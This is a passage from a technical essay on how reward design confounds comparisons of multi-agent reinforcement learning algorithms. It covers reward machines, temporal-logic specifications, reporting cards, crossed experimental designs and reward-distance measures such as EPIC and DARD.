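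*Automata-Conditioned Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives each agent its own task, written as an automaton, a similar machine that only records whether the agent has finished. The team earns a reward when every agent has finished. The paper also adds a potential-based bonus when an agent completes its own task, and in its tests this bonus was crucial for learning the best policies. The automata do not specify the bonus, so they would not be enough to reproduce the reward.

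*ARM-FM* (2025) uses large pretrained AI models to write reward machines, and *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) studies how to learn and run them despite noise. In a noisy environment, one false report of an event can put the machine in the wrong state and make later rewards wrong too.

### Temporal logic

A reward defined on the same events in two environments may not express the same task in both. *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL* (Littman, Topcu and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an agent that should reach a goal without ever entering a bad state. Action $a_1$ always leads through a bad state for one step and then to the goal. Action $a_2$ leads safely to the goal with probability $1-p$, but otherwise leaves the agent in a bad state forever. The agent should choose $a_2$ whenever $p$ is below 1, because $a_1$ always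 fails the task.

Suppose the agent earns 1 point for reaching the goal and loses $r$ points for each step in a bad state, with a discount factor of 0.8. An agent that is stuck forever loses $r/(1-0.8) = 5r$. Counting from the step after the choice, $a_2$ has the higher return only if

$$0.8(1-p) - 5pr > 0.8 - r, \quad\text{or}\quad r(1-5p) > 0.8p .$$

Any penalty above 0.16 works at $p = 0.1$, but no penalty works at $p = 0.3$, because the left side is then negative for every positive $r$. A designer who tested the reward only at $p = 0.1$ would miss the problem.

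Littman and colleagues propose writing the task as a logical formula meaning "avoid bad states until you reach the goal". One visit to a bad state then counts as failure whatever happens later, so $a_2$ is the better choice at every $p$ below 1. Their language, GLTL, adapts linear temporal logic, which is used to specify what must be true always, eventually or until something else becomes true. A task in ordinary temporal logic can require an agent to stay in a good state forever, but no finite number of trials can distinguish a policy that never leaves that state from one that very rarely does. GLTL avoids this problem by giving each requirement a fixed chance of expiring at every step.

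That chance of expiry can make the best policy depend on the size of the environment. Suppose it is 1% per step, and an agent can take a safe 20-step route or a 2-step shortcut with a 50% chance of meeting a bad state. The safe route succeeds about 82% of the time and the shortcut 49%. On a larger map where both routes are ten times longer, the safe route succeeds 13% of the time and the shortcut 41%, so the agent should take the shortcut. Researchers who use such formulas therefore need to report the chance of expiry, just as they would a discount factor.

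### Rewards without weights

Designers can also leave the weights out of the environment. Multi-objective benchmarks such as MOMAland return a vector of rewards, with one number for each objective. For SMAC, the vector might contain damage dealt, enemy kills, allied deaths and victory.

*A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) argues that a single reward makes engineers guess at trade-offs that other people should decide. Doubling the weight on an objective may not double how well the agent achieves it. The guide describes two studies of a clutch that had to engage quickly and smoothly. The first combined both aims in one reward and got acceptable results. The second tried several ways to balance them and found some policies better than the first study's.

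Many learning algorithms need a single reward number, so researchers still have to choose how to weight the reward components for training. But if the environment provides the components as a vector, the weights become a visible training setting, and readers can recompute the returns of existing agents under other weights.

Episode totals are not enough to recompute some rewards. For SMAC's default reward, for example, readers would need the vector at every step, because the reward takes an absolute value and agents therefore also receive reward when enemies heal.

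### Separate scores for base tasks and coordination

Reporting scores by component can provide information that a total does not. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (Tessera, Szecsenyi et al., 2026) introduced ALEM, a survival game in which three agents explore, craft and fight. The paper separates achievements that involve coordination from the rest, called base achievements. The table shows results on the Hard setting, as percentages of the maximum reward in each category. The MARL rows show the best of four algorithms at each training length.

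| Team | Base | Coordination | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.8 | 17.5 | 15.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 11.8 | 4.2 | 8.6 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 5.9 | 9.5 | 7.4 |
| MARL, 100 million steps | 12.2 | 5.6 | 9.4 |
| MARL, 1 billion steps | 13.6 | 17.6 | 15.3 |

GPT-5.4 is much worse than Gemma at coordination but has a higher total, although the confidence intervals for their totals overlap. The maximum reward is 217 points for base achievements and 159 for coordination, so coordination makes up 42% of the total. If coordination made up more than about 53%, Gemma would have the higher total. The table also shows that the MARL agents' gains from longer training came mostly from coordination.

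The scores differ from the rewards that the MARL agents train on. By default, each agent earns its own rewards, including one for health, and only the agents that take part in a coordinated action receive its bonus. An achievement counts toward the scores once per episode if any agent unlocks it.

Tessera and colleagues also tested the larger Gemma 4 31B in four versions of the same world. They compared only base scores because some versions had no coordination tasks. The model scored 12.8% alone, 11.4% with teammates, 10.1% when the agents also had specialised skills, and 7.3% in the full game on Hard. They conclude that the multi-agent structure makes the game harder. But the full game also offers extra achievements, so part of the drop may come from agents spending time on coordination instead of base tasks.

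Another test fits that explanation. On Hard, the same model scored 10.1% on base tasks and 0.7% on coordination when its instructions covered only the basic game. When Tessera and colleagues added the coordination rules and hints about nearby opportunities, its coordination score rose to 8.8% and its base score fell to 7.3%. The language models were not trained on ALEM's rewards, so they got their goals from these instructions, which also list the achievements. Changing an agent's observations or instructions may therefore also change the information it has about the reward.

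### A specification card

Hu and colleagues ask researchers to state which assumptions an evaluation changes. They note that researchers studying larger teams often don't report whether the reward structure stays fixed. Researchers could publish this information on a short specification card with each result. The example card below describes SMAC's original experiments on 2m_vs_1z, where the Zealot has 100 health and 50 shield points. Its step limit comes from the D4MARL documentation.

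| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Event weights | 1 per point of enemy health or shield lost, 10 per kill, 200 for a win, nothing for allied losses |
| Other rules | Absolute value of the damage and kill points combined |
| Scaling | Multiply by 20/360 |
| Clipping | None |
| Sharing | Every agent receives the full team reward |
| Discount factor | 0.99 |
| Termination | One side is dead, or 150 steps have passed |
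| Version | StarCraft II 4.6.2, plus the exact version of the SMAC code |
| Training reward | SMAC default |
| Evaluation metric | Win rate |

Gorsane and colleagues' reporting template could include the card as an additional section. The card should also list any rewards that the learning algorithm adds or rescales, and what agents can observe or read about the reward.

The entry for how rewards are shared can matter as much as the weights. Urgun and Gungor trained cooks in a kitchen where one cook has to pass ingredients across a counter to the other. They either gave the bonus for each useful step to the cook who performed it or split it equally between both cooks. The average return was 65.6 with shared bonuses and 0.4 when only the acting cook received them, which left the cook who passed the ingredients with no bonus for doing so. The difference matters only for learners that keep each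 agent's reward separate, because the sum is the same either way.

A list of reward weights can be misleading if the total is clipped. Urgun and Gungor build rewards from up to 12 named parts and, in Overcooked, clip the sum to between −8 and 8. If two parts give a cook 6 and 5 points, the cook receives 8 instead of 11. They record the difference as a separate adjustment so that the published parts still add up to the reward the agents trained on.

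Making rewards easy to swap also makes selective reporting easier. A researcher could try 20 reward modules and publish results only for the one that favours a new method. Benchmark maintainers could discourage this by keeping an official default and asking researchers to report results on it alongside any others. The card could also state how many rewards the researcher tried and how they chose among them.

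Urgun and Gungor had a language model write and revise rewards, chose the best ones using two random seeds, then froze the reward code and trained new agents on five other seeds. This guards against choosing a reward because of a lucky training run. It does not show whether the rewards would suit other algorithms, because they tested every candidate with the same version of MAPPO.

Methods that learn from goals instead of rewards need a card too, because a goal can also give credit for partial success, as one did in Connector. The card should include the code that defines the goal and list the parts of the state the goal uses.

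## Designing and analysing comparisons that separate the two

To find out whether QMIX needs dense rewards, researchers would have to train it and the algorithms it is compared with on both dense and sparse rewards in the same environments. A *crossed design* runs every combination of the chosen algorithms, rewards and environments, including those that a bundled benchmark leaves out.

### Setting up the experiment

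Suppose researchers want to compare five algorithms. They could proceed as follows.

1. Choose the environments. Four StarCraft-style battles would do, if they differ in ways that might matter, such as whether the enemies start in fixed or random places. Each battle keeps the same observations and termination rule under every reward.
2. Choose rewards that make sense in all of them. Every battle has damage, kills and victories, so the researchers could use SMAC's default reward, a reward for kills and victories, and a reward for victories alone. With a separate reward module, switching between them takes one line of code.
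3. Fix one outcome metric, such as win rate, that stays the same whatever the agents trained on. Gorsane and colleagues recommend testing the best policy found during training in 320 new episodes. "Best" should also mean the same thing under every reward, or the reward will affect which policy the researchers test as well as what the agents learn.
4. Tune every algorithm equally under every reward. Gorsane and colleagues already ask for an equal computing budget for each baseline. Trying 20 settings once for each algorithm and reward takes 300 runs in a single practice battle, which should not be one of the four in the experiment.
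5. Train each combination with several random seeds. Gorsane and colleagues' protocol uses ten.
6. Analyse how each algorithm's lead over the others changes with the reward and the environment.

### What the scores can show

Let $y_{aers}$ be the win rate of algorithm $a$ in environment $e$ after training on reward $r$ with seed $s$. A standard model splits it into parts:

$$y_{aers} = \mu + E_e + R_r + (ER)_{er} + A_a + (AE)_{ae} + (AR)_{ar} + (AER)_{aer} + \varepsilon_{aers}$$

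Here $\mu$ is the overall mean, and the effects of each kind average to zero.

| Term | Question it answers | With one reward per environment |
|---|---|---|
| $E$, $R$ and $ER$ | How hard are the environments, the rewards and their combinations for all the algorithms? | Only the sum of the three is known |
| $A$ | Which algorithm is best on average? | Known only for the pairs in the benchmark |
| $AE$ | Does an algorithm's advantage depend on the environment? | Unknown |
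| $AR$ | Does its advantage depend on the reward? | Unknown |
| $AER$ | Does the reward's effect on its advantage differ between environments? | Unknown |
| $\varepsilon$ | How much do scores vary between seeds? | Known |

When two algorithms run in the same environment under the same reward, subtracting one score from the other cancels $\mu$, $E$, $R$ and $ER$. The difference comes from $A$, $AE$, $AR$ and $AER$, plus noise. If each environment has its own reward, $AE$, $AR$ and $AER$ always appear as one sum.

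The next table gives invented leads of algorithm A over algorithm B, in percentage points of win rate.

| Battle | Default reward | Kills and victories | Victories only | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| 2 | 12 | 6 | −6 | 4 |
| 3 | 8 | 2 | −10 | 0 |
| 4 | 8 | −2 | −18 | −4 |
| Average | 10 | 4 | −8 | 2 |

If a benchmark came with only the default reward, it would show A ahead in every battle. Over all three rewards, A's average lead is just 2 points, and with the victories-only reward it trails by 8. That reward shifts the lead by −10 from its average, and battle 4 shifts it by −6. Adding both shifts to the average gives a predicted lead of $2 - 10 - 6 = -14$ for the victories-only reward in battle 4. The actual lead is −18, and the remaining −4 is the three-way interaction.

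If the standard deviation between seeds is 15 points and each combination has ten seeds, the lead in any one cell has a standard error of $15\sqrt{2/10} \approx 6.7$ points, so most leads in the table would be statistically indistinguishable from zero. But the change in A's lead from the default reward to victories only, averaged over all four battles, has a standard error of 4.7, and the observed change of −18 is nearly four times as large. The crossed design is this precise because every battle contributes to the estimate of the reward's effect.

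Whether an interaction exists can depend on the scale used to measure it. Suppose B wins 50% of its games and A wins 70% under one reward, while B wins 90% and A wins 98% under another. A's lead shrinks from 20 percentage points to 8, but its odds of winning rise from 2.3 times B's to 5.4 times B's. Researchers should say in advance which scale they will use. A reversal, where A leads under one reward and trails under another, appears on both scales.

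Gorsane and colleagues combine tasks using the interquartile mean, the average of the middle half of the scores, because a few extreme runs can't distort it. Pooling scores across rewards before taking this mean would be risky. If an algorithm fails whenever it trains on victories alone, and those runs make up the lowest third of its scores, the interquartile mean discards three quarters of the failures. Calculating the mean separately for each reward avoids this.

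### Counting the runs

Comparing five algorithms on four environments with three rewards and ten seeds takes $5 \times 4 \times 3 \times 10 = 600$ training runs, plus tuning runs. With one reward per environment, it would take 200 plus tuning. A first test of whether QMIX's lead over IPPO depends on the reward takes only 80 training runs, using two algorithms, two environments, two rewards and ten seeds.

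A *fractional design* saves runs by leaving out some combinations. If the three-way interaction is zero, one algorithm's lead over another in all 12 cells of the table depends on only six numbers: an overall lead, three differences between battles and two differences between rewards. Six well-chosen cells are enough to estimate these numbers, which halves the number of runs to 300. For example, the researchers could run the default reward in all four battles and the other two rewards only in battle 1.

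In the invented example, switching from the default reward to the victories-only reward lowers A's lead by 10 points in battle 1. Under the fractional design's assumption that the drop is the same in battle 4, the predicted lead there is −2, but the true lead is −18. The six cells provide no way to detect this error. Running eight cells, or 400 runs in total, would leave two to check the assumption. The chosen cells also have to connect the battles through shared rewards. If battles 1 and 2 used only the default reward and battles 3 and 4 used only the others, differences between the two pairs of battles could not be separated from the effects of their rewards.

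Fractions are also useful for finding out which part of a reward matters. A designer can include or leave out points for damage, points for kills and penalties for allied deaths, which makes eight possible rewards if victory always pays. Half of them will do for a start:

- victory alone;
- victory, damage and kills;
- victory, damage and allied deaths;
- victory, kills and allied deaths.

These four show the effect of damage points only if kill points and death penalties don't interact, because the design can't separate that interaction from the effect of damage points.

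Fast simulators make such savings less necessary. *MDP Playground* (Rajan, Borja Diaz and colleagues, 2019) reports that one training run on its small artificial tasks takes about 35 seconds on a single laptop core, so 600 runs would take about six hours. A run of the same algorithm on an Atari game took four days of processor time, so 600 would take more than six years on one processor. For battles, researchers could run the full design in SMAX and then repeat a few combinations in the slower SMAC to check whether the result holds.

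### Changing payoffs in games with one state

In *Empirically Evaluating Multiagent Learning Algorithms*, Zawadzki, Lipson and Leyton-Brown (2008) describe a large experiment in which payoffs varied and the dynamics were trivial. They had players repeat each of 600 two-player matrix games many times, and they rescaled all payoffs to lie between 0 and 1. The games came from thirteen generators, each producing random games of one type, and had two to ten actions per player.

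Eleven algorithms played every game against one another and against copies of themselves, in both roles, for a total of $11 \times 11 \times 600 = 72{,}600$ matches. Each match lasted 100,000 rounds, and the score was the average reward over the last 10,000.

Q-learning had the highest average score, 0.714. A more sophisticated algorithm called RV was statistically tied with it at 0.710, and random play scored 0.480. Q-learning was best or tied for best on 10 of the 13 types of game. On the other three (Grab the Dollar, Guess Two Thirds of the Average and Minimum Effort), two very simple methods did better. One plays the best response to its opponent's past actions, and the other always plays the equilibrium that gives it the highest reward.

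Zawadzki and colleagues' results are good evidence that payoffs alone can change a ranking, although the study was not designed to separate rewards from environments. Their games have no maps, observations or starting positions that could explain the change. The number of actions varied, but 12 of the 13 generators, including those three, used the same range of sizes. However, the comparison is complicated by a difference in information, because the two simple methods were given their payoffs at the start, while Q-learning had to learn them.

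The best algorithm also depended on the opponent, which is part of the dynamics a learner faces. Q-learning was not among the best choices against AWESOME and Meta, two opponents that switch between simpler strategies. A multi-agent benchmark with fixed opponents or teammates could therefore treat them as another crossed factor.

The experiment falls short of the crossed design in two ways. Its outcome metric is the training reward, so averages across games depend on how the researchers rescaled the payoffs. Zawadzki and colleagues also tuned the algorithms unevenly. They took most settings from earlier papers, including step sizes for GIGA-WoLF that its designer had chosen to produce smooth curves, but replaced RV's published settings after seeing them perform very poorly. That difference may explain some of RV's lead over GIGA-WoLF.

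They ran each match only once, and proved that this was the better use of their computer time. If true results vary between games with variance $\sigma_g^2$ and between seeds with variance $\sigma_s^2$, the average of $N$ runs spread evenly over $G$ games has variance

$$\frac{\sigma_g^2}{G} + \frac{\sigma_s^2}{N}.$$

Spreading a fixed number of runs $N$ over more games always lowers the standard error. If the standard deviation is 10 points between games and 15 between seeds, ten runs on each of four games give a standard error of 5.5 points, and one run on each of 40 games gives 2.9. The same reasoning applies to benchmarks that can generate many battles at random, if the aim is to learn about such battles in general. Researchers who want to learn about one particular battle still need many seeds on it.

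### Separate controls for transitions and rewards

MDP Playground has only one agent, but it comes closer to a crossed design because its users set the difficulty of the transitions and the rewards separately. They can add a chance that an action leads to the wrong state, and they can make the rewards noisy, delayed or rarer. In the main experiments, the program builds a random world with eight states and eight actions, and rewards the agent for passing through certain states or sequences of states.

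In one experiment, Rajan and colleagues crossed several levels of transition noise with several levels of reward noise. They trained DQN, Rainbow (an improved version of DQN) and A3C (which learns a policy directly) with ten seeds per combination. They then tested the agents without noise, so the test was the same for every condition.

Even a 2% chance of landing in the wrong state clearly lowered scores during training, whereas agents could still learn when the standard deviation of the reward noise was as large as the reward itself. Transition noise did much less damage in the noise-free tests, where A3C scored higher after training with some of it. Rajan and colleagues suggest that A3C explores too little by itself and that the noise makes up for this. The benefit was clear only when reward noise was fairly low, so the effect of transition noise depended on the level of reward noise. An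 experiment that varied one kind of noise at a time could have missed this.

Another test shows why tuning matters. The scores of one version of DQN rose in proportion to the density of rewards, while the other algorithms' scores did not. Rajan and colleagues traced the difference to that version's exploration rate, which stayed constant while the others' fell over time. A single setting probably explains why the algorithms seemed to differ in how much they depended on dense rewards.

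Even here, the reward depends partly on the environment. The program rewards only sequences of states that the transition function allows, so changing the transitions can change which rewards are possible. The small tasks do seem to be informative about larger ones. Rajan and colleagues compared the effects of four settings in their small tasks and in Atari games or simulated robots, and the rank correlation was at least 0.7 in 19 of 24 cases. They do not cover multi-agent learning, which would also need controls for what each agent sees and which agents receive each reward.

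### Choosing rewards that really differ

A crossed design wastes runs if two of its rewards are nearly equivalent. Comparing reward values directly is a poor check for this, because scaling or potential-based shaping can change every value without changing the best policies. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) introduced EPIC, a distance between rewards that ignores such changes and requires no training.

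EPIC first removes any shaping. It replaces each reward with

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big],$$

where $S$ and $S'$ are states drawn independently from the same distribution and $A$ is a random action. To see why this works, add a shaping bonus $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward, and let $m$ be the average potential of a random state. The bonus contributes

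$$[\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)] + \gamma[\gamma m - \Phi(s')] - [\gamma m - \Phi(s)] - \gamma[\gamma m - m] = 0 .$$

EPIC then calculates the correlation $\rho$ between the two converted rewards over a sample of transitions and defines the distance as $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$. The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites.

In a small grid world, Gleave and colleagues found a distance of 0 between two rewards that looked quite different, one sparse and one dense. Two other rewards were 0.27 apart although they had the same best policy when every move succeeded. If the agent sometimes slipped, only one of them made a detour around a cliff worthwhile.

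Two rewards with a distance of 0 can still differ in how easy they are to learn from. Devlin and Kudenko's experiments showed that shaping can decide whether agents find the best outcome. Researchers who want to know whether an algorithm needs dense rewards should therefore choose a sparse and a dense reward with a distance close to 0, so that both set the same goal. To test whether a ranking holds for different goals, they should choose rewards that are far apart.

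EPIC can also miss a difference between rewards if its sample doesn't cover it. Gleave and colleagues designed a reward with a false goal in a part of a maze that random movement rarely reaches. Agents trained on this reward did very badly, but its EPIC distance from the true reward was only 0.017 in a sample of random movement. The distance was 0.397 when the sample also included an expert's behaviour.

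Another problem is that EPIC considers transitions that can never happen, such as a robot jumping across a room. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, proposed a distance called DARD that uses a model of the environment's dynamics. Its correction also removes shaping, but it draws the next states from the model:

$$C_T(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S'') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S',A,S'')\big].$$

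Here $S'$ is a state that the agent could reach from $s$, and $S''$ is one it could reach from $s'$.

Wulfe and colleagues tested EPIC and DARD on a task where an agent has to reach a goal while avoiding bouncing balls. One of their rewards was equivalent to the true reward for possible transitions and random for impossible ones. Its distance from the true reward was 0.64 under EPIC and 0 under DARD. Agents trained on it did as well as the others, so DARD was more useful for that environment. DARD works poorly where all nearby transitions have almost the same reward, such as when a robot moves in tiny steps and its reward depends on its distance from a goal.

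The DARD distance between two rewards depends on the environment. They may be close in one battle and far apart in another, so a crossed design with four battles would need four distances for each pair of rewards. EPIC's formula doesn't include the dynamics, although in practice its sample of transitions usually comes from some environment. Both methods require the two rewards to be defined on the same states and actions, so they can't compare a reward from a battle with one from a warehouse.

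Sampling is also difficult in large games. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, point out that a 10×10 grid has 10,000 pairs of states, but an agent that moves one square at a time can make fewer than 400 different transitions. They argue that EPIC and DARD become unreliable when most transitions are missing from the sample. Their own distance, SRRD, adds terms to compensate, and they tested it on domains including StarCraft II. They also suggest using such distances to screen rewards before training.

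None of these distances was built to compare several agents' rewards at once, and *STARC* (2023), which gives stronger guarantees for a single agent, lists the multi-agent case as future work. Comparing rewards one agent at a time can be misleading. Multiplying one player's payoffs by 10 leaves each player's reward at a distance of 0 from the original, but it can change the game if an algorithm trains on the sum of the players' rewards.

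A small distance between two rewards can also be misleading. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, joint cooperation gives each player 3 and joint defection gives each player 1. Lowering a lone defector's payoff from 5 to 3.1 still leaves defection as each player's best choice, but at 2.9 joint cooperation also becomes an equilibrium. The EPIC distance between the 3.1 and 2.9 versions of a player's reward is only about 0.03 when all four outcomes are weighted equally. One agent with a fixed partner would lose at most 0.1 points by choosing according to the wrong version, but two learning agents could each receive three times as much if the change moved them from joint defection to joint cooperation.

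### Meaningless pairs, common rewards and the choice of metric

A strict crossed design, which tests every reward rule in every environment, works best within a family of environments that share the same events. Outside such a family, some combinations make no sense, such as rewarding damage in a warehouse. Crossing a broader feature, such as whether agents are rewarded for intermediate progress, doesn't fully solve the problem. Progress would mean dealing damage in a battle and picking up shelves in a warehouse, so the reward rule would still change with the environment.

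Other combinations are possible but uninformative. On 2m_vs_1z, where the first kill is also the win, two of the three rewards in the example would differ only in scale. Researchers can leave out such combinations if they decide this before seeing the results. As in any fractional design, they then have to make assumptions about the missing results in the final analysis.

Some algorithms, such as QMIX, require a common reward, so the simplest solution is to use common rewards for the main experiment, then add runs with individual rewards for the algorithms that accept them. If three of the five do, one extra reward takes another $3 \times 4 \times 10 = 120$ runs. These runs can show whether sharing the reward changes the ranking of those three. A user choosing between QMIX on the summed reward and IPPO on individual rewards might still want to compare them directly, but the result would apply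 to each algorithm together with its reward.

The outcome metric is the hardest choice to defend, because it defines success. By win rate, a team that wins 80% of its battles with one survivor is better than a team that wins 75% without losing anyone. Win rate also gives an advantage to the victories-only reward, which trains agents directly on the metric. This advantage matters more when researchers compare rewards than when they compare algorithms trained on the same reward.

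Zawadzki and colleagues found that two reasonable metrics, regret and reward, can disagree. Regret is how much more a player could have earned by always playing the best single action against the same opponent moves. In most of their games, low regret went with high reward. But in the Traveler's Dilemma, where the only equilibrium is one of the worst outcomes, nearly every algorithm earned more in matches where it had more regret, so judging those matches by regret would favor the ones with lower reward.

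Researchers can name one main metric in advance and publish the wins, survivors and length of every test battle, so that others can rescore the agents. If one method wins more often and another loses fewer soldiers, readers will have to decide which result matters more to them.
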